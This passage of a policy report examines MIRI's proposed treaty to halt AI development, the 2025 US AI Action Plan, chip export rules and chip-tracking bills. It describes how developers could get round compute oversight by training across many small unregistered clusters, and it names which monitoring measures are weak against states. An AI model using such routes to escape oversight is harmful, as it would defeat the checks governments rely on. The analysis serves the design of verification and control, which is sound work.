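Barnett cites estimates of that progress ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. At the lower rate, the two-year run on 16 H100s would take eight months after one year of progress and less than a month after three. At the higher rate, it would take 12 days after one year. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the team doubts is possible and thinks would be wrong anyway.

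The team proposes banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce this ban because few people do the work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them, keep track of where they work, and pay them to do something else.

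This answer gets weaker as AI systems do more of the research. Scher and colleagues judged in their draft that running the models of August 2025 would do little to bring superintelligence closer, so people could keep using them. Models have improved a lot since then. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop another model that is. If today's best models fit that description, governments would already have to monitor inference as well as training, including on small clusters. Deleting the models would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copies remain.

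### Training spread over many sites

The limit of 16 H100s does little to restrict training if a developer can link many small clusters over the internet. Rahman simulated this and found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training without using any cluster large enough to need registration. Training this way is inefficient, and hardware costs rise steeply, to billions of dollars for the largest models. The simulation extrapolates well beyond published runs of this kind, the largest of which used about half the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations. Even so, Rahman expects the gap in enforcement to grow.

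Some critics conclude that the whole approach is hopeless. The scholar Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governments could control it only by controlling all the world's networked computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as the strongest sceptical position.

Rahman replies that spreading out creates other evidence, because the developer has to buy more chips, hire more people who might talk, and run more sites that inspectors might find. The paper therefore recommends a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections like the 18 a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. It also recommends requiring registration of clusters with a lot of memory, even if they are not especially fast.

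Rahman thinks these measures together would restore oversight. That is plausible for a private company, which would struggle to hide such large purchases. It is less convincing for a government, because Rahman rates no single measure better than "medium" against a state, and whistleblower programmes only "low".

### If a country leaves

The draft agreement lets countries keep their chips, chip factories and existing models. A country that withdrew could therefore restart large-scale training almost at once, although building superintelligence would presumably take much longer. If the world had destroyed its chips and closed the factories, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

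Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time and try to limit the danger in other ways. The council could cap the number of chips made each year. Any transfer of chip-making equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, so that a country could not easily join, build up an industry and then leave. Chips in known places are also easier for other countries to disable.

That last point matters most if sanctions fail, and it makes the agreement similar to the threats of sabotage that the team had rated as carrying a high risk of war. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement on others. The time they would have to respond depends on which country leaves. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six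 months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The agreement could survive a smaller country's departure for some time, but if the United States or China left, the other would have very little time to respond.

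## How was the submission received, and how much of it became US policy?

The submission attracted very little public attention. The clearest reaction is one sentence by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed several of the comments soon after the deadline. He thought every respondent had faced an awkward choice between saying what was needed and saying what the administration would listen to. In his view, Anthropic had held back for tactical reasons, whereas MIRI was the sort of organisation that would politely refuse to do so. He was commenting on MIRI's candour rather than its recommendations, which he may not have read.

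The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* discussed only the comments from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the organisation shares MIRI's concern about extinction. MIRI's submission seems to have received no official reply or detailed criticism, so the government's actions are the best guide to what it thought of MIRI's ideas.

### The Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The first part opens by stating that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". MIRI, by contrast, wants the race to stop before anyone wins it, and its *Summary* (2026) of the team's May 2025 agenda repeats its preference for an off switch and a long halt.

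The MIRI team and the administration both wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, but for different reasons. The MIRI team valued a lead because it would give the country time to stop AI development. The administration expected new dangers to appear first in American models, which would give it early warning of what its adversaries would soon have.

MIRI's team and the administration also drew different conclusions from the same technical problem. According to the Plan, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood", and their makers often cannot explain a particular output. MIRI's team made much the same observation and concluded that nobody should build superintelligence yet. The administration was concerned that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, so it asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme on understanding and controlling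 them.

The table compares the measures MIRI proposed with the Plan and with later policy. "Adopted" means only that the Plan recommended the measure. The measures in the last two rows come from the team's other papers, because MIRI's summaries of the submission do not mention them.

| Measure | Action Plan, July 2025 | Result | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capacity and model evaluation | Federal tests of frontier models with their developers; more AI researchers in government | Adopted | IFP has asked for at least $84 million a year for the federal testing centre |
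| US technological leadership | The main aim | Adopted | Still official policy |
| Export control enforcement | Closer monitoring of chips abroad; new controls on parts of chip-making machines | Adopted | Looser rules for some sales to China, tighter ones for remote access |
| Limits on dangerous proliferation | Protection against theft, but support for open models | Partly adopted | No export classification for model weights |
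| Verification research | Nothing | Absent | IFP has recommended it |
| Coordination with China | Diplomacy against Chinese influence | Opposed | Trade deal involving export controls |
| Chip location verification | Agencies should "explore" it | Partly adopted | One option in a bill before Congress |
| Preparation for a halt | Nothing | Absent | Trump has endorsed safeguards or a "kill switch" |

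The plan assigned model testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI was to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, look for security flaws, and examine foreign AI for backdoors. These assignments did not include testing for loss of control, MIRI's main worry. Intelligence agencies were to gather more information about foreign frontier projects. A government that did all this would know far more about AI, as MIRI wanted, but would mostly be looking for dangers that come from people.

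The Plan is less favourable to limits on proliferation. It encourages American companies to publish open models and leaves the choice "fundamentally up to the developer". But the administration wanted to help developers defend themselves against hackers and disloyal staff. It also proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, which would make a pathogen harder to produce even if the instructions were freely available.

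Calling the Plan "opposed" to MIRI's position on China is a judgement about its direction, because nothing in it rules out talks with Beijing. MIRI's team wants a treaty that binds the United States and China equally. Under the Plan, the State and Commerce departments were to use international bodies to promote innovation and counter "authoritarian influence". For export controls, the administration preferred agreements among groups of allies to relying on multilateral treaty bodies alone.

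The Action Plan's closest provision to emergency control of AI is a proposal that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. These agreements would give the government a claim on some of the data centres that a halt would have to cover, but it would use them to run more AI during a war.

### Did the submission influence the Plan?

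Dean Ball, the Plan's organising author, discussed the drafting in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview soon after he left OSTP. He found a small number of the public comments "extremely useful", such as specific, practical suggestions about power for data centres. But he had done most of his research before he joined the White House, and by late April the draft was about 75 per cent similar to the final version. The comment period had closed in mid-March, so a submission had roughly six weeks to affect most of the text. Ball spent the next two and a half months mainly on working with the agencies that would have to carry out the Plan.

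Other organizations had also proposed several of the measures that appear in both MIRI's list and the Plan. IFP had asked for better model evaluation and export enforcement, and Anthropic had asked for more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office.

Other respondents recognised their own ideas in the administration's work. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* listed proposals that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had shared with the administration, including export controls, model evaluation, and research on interpretability and control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) welcomed "many of the key issues we raised" in the accompanying orders. Neither organisation showed that its comment had caused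 these policies, and MIRI would have no better claim. Credit can't be determined from the Plan either, because the National Science Foundation's notice allowed comments to be reused without attribution.

MIRI's less common requests are a better test of its influence, because fewer others made them. The Plan leaves out coordination with China and research into verifying agreements. It also leaves out any preparation for a halt, although Van Beek had asked for a moratorium and ControlAI for outright bans. This is roughly what one would expect if MIRI had no influence, though the submission could still have added a little weight to measures that many people already supported.

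The Plan's format may partly explain why it left out an international halt. Ball wanted actions that agencies could take immediately with their existing legal powers and money, and a halt would need much more. Verification research would have fit those limits, since the Plan already gave DARPA a research programme on AI control and could have added another. The administration more likely left out verification research because it did not want the kind of agreement such research would serve.

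Ball had expected critics to call the Plan reckless, or to complain that it focused too much on risk, too little, or on the wrong risks. By his account it was well received, though he thought some newspaper coverage portrayed it as reckless. The good reception helped him inside the government, where more agencies began asking for OSTP's views. This matters because the Plan is a set of recommendations, which Ball thought would be harder to carry out than to write.

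### Chip policy since 2025

In May 2025, MIRI also commented on the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's tiered system for exports of AI chips. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) generally supported the system and suggested changes to its limits on compute and its definition of controlled models. It also discussed "a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development", so the team had raised the idea of a pause with the government by May, whether or not its March submission mentioned one.

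That same month, after protests from industry and foreign governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The team's comment was about export controls in general, so some of its advice could still apply to later rules.

The status of the old rule remained unclear for more than a year. The government formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration thus remained interested in controlling chips but gave up a legal tool for controlling the models trained on them.

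The US government eased its controls on the chips themselves, so China could get better ones, but it also required more information about who would use them. On 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began to decide case by case. BIS says an independent laboratory has to check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant has to list any remote users that are based in China or seven other places, or are owned by companies there.

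In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they also needed a licence to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this requirement dated from 2023 and remained in force after enforcement of the Diffusion Rule ended.

A Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data centre abroad. To address this, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already provided it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

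"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s.

MIRI's draft agreement would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. It would also ban training runs that reach 10^24 operations, which 760 H100s running at half their maximum speed could do in about 15 days. Chinese companies could therefore do such a run without triggering the new US requirement. This is consistent with the US rule's purpose, which is to limit China's access to computing power. The rule sets no limit on what anyone trains.

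BIS (2026) announced the measure as a rule on "super intelligence" technology and applied the term to current chips and servers. Officials who use the term this way may not share MIRI's worries about machines that greatly outperform people.

### Chip tracking in Congress

Congress may go further than the Plan on chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to detect smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah,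 of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists who asked it to confirm the story.

The bill might not lead to location checks. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lists them as one of about four options. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Another option is periodic inspection of the buyer's site. Rehman objects that smugglers could hide the evidence if they knew when inspectors were coming. The objection is sound, and the MIRI team's draft agreement provides for surprise inspections for the same reason.

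In early December 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach this and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for the first time. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the bills' supporters needed. One of the other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Those chips are a generation ahead of the H200.

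If the tracking bill passes and the Commerce Department chooses location checks, the United States will require a technology that the MIRI team considers useful for a halt. However, the bill's sponsors want to stop chips from being smuggled to China, and inspectors would learn little about chips in American data centres from a system built for that purpose.

### Testing, China and the kill switch

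The government's capacity to test models still looks small for the task. IFP, a mainstream think tank, later recommended that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. It also called for faster development of verification technology, which was part of MIRI's list.

The United States has been willing to bargain with China over export controls. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in autumn 2025, the United States suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule that had extended trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains that China in return suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, and agreed to license exports of several other materials. The trade deal did not limit AI development,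 but it suggests that a future US government could try to exchange export controls for inspections of data centres.

President Trump came closest to endorsing an off switch in a Fox Business interview broadcast in April 2026. Asked whether AI needed safeguards or a "kill switch", he replied that "there should be". The question combined two different things, so his answer commits him to little. Anthony Aguirre took it as support for a way to shut down advanced AI systems in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). He argued that software safeguards would not be enough and that chips should have built-in controls, like those that let a phone's owner disable it remotely. His institute had already made prototypes. Such hardware could also help enforce an international halt, but governments would first have to agree on one and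 decide who could give the order.
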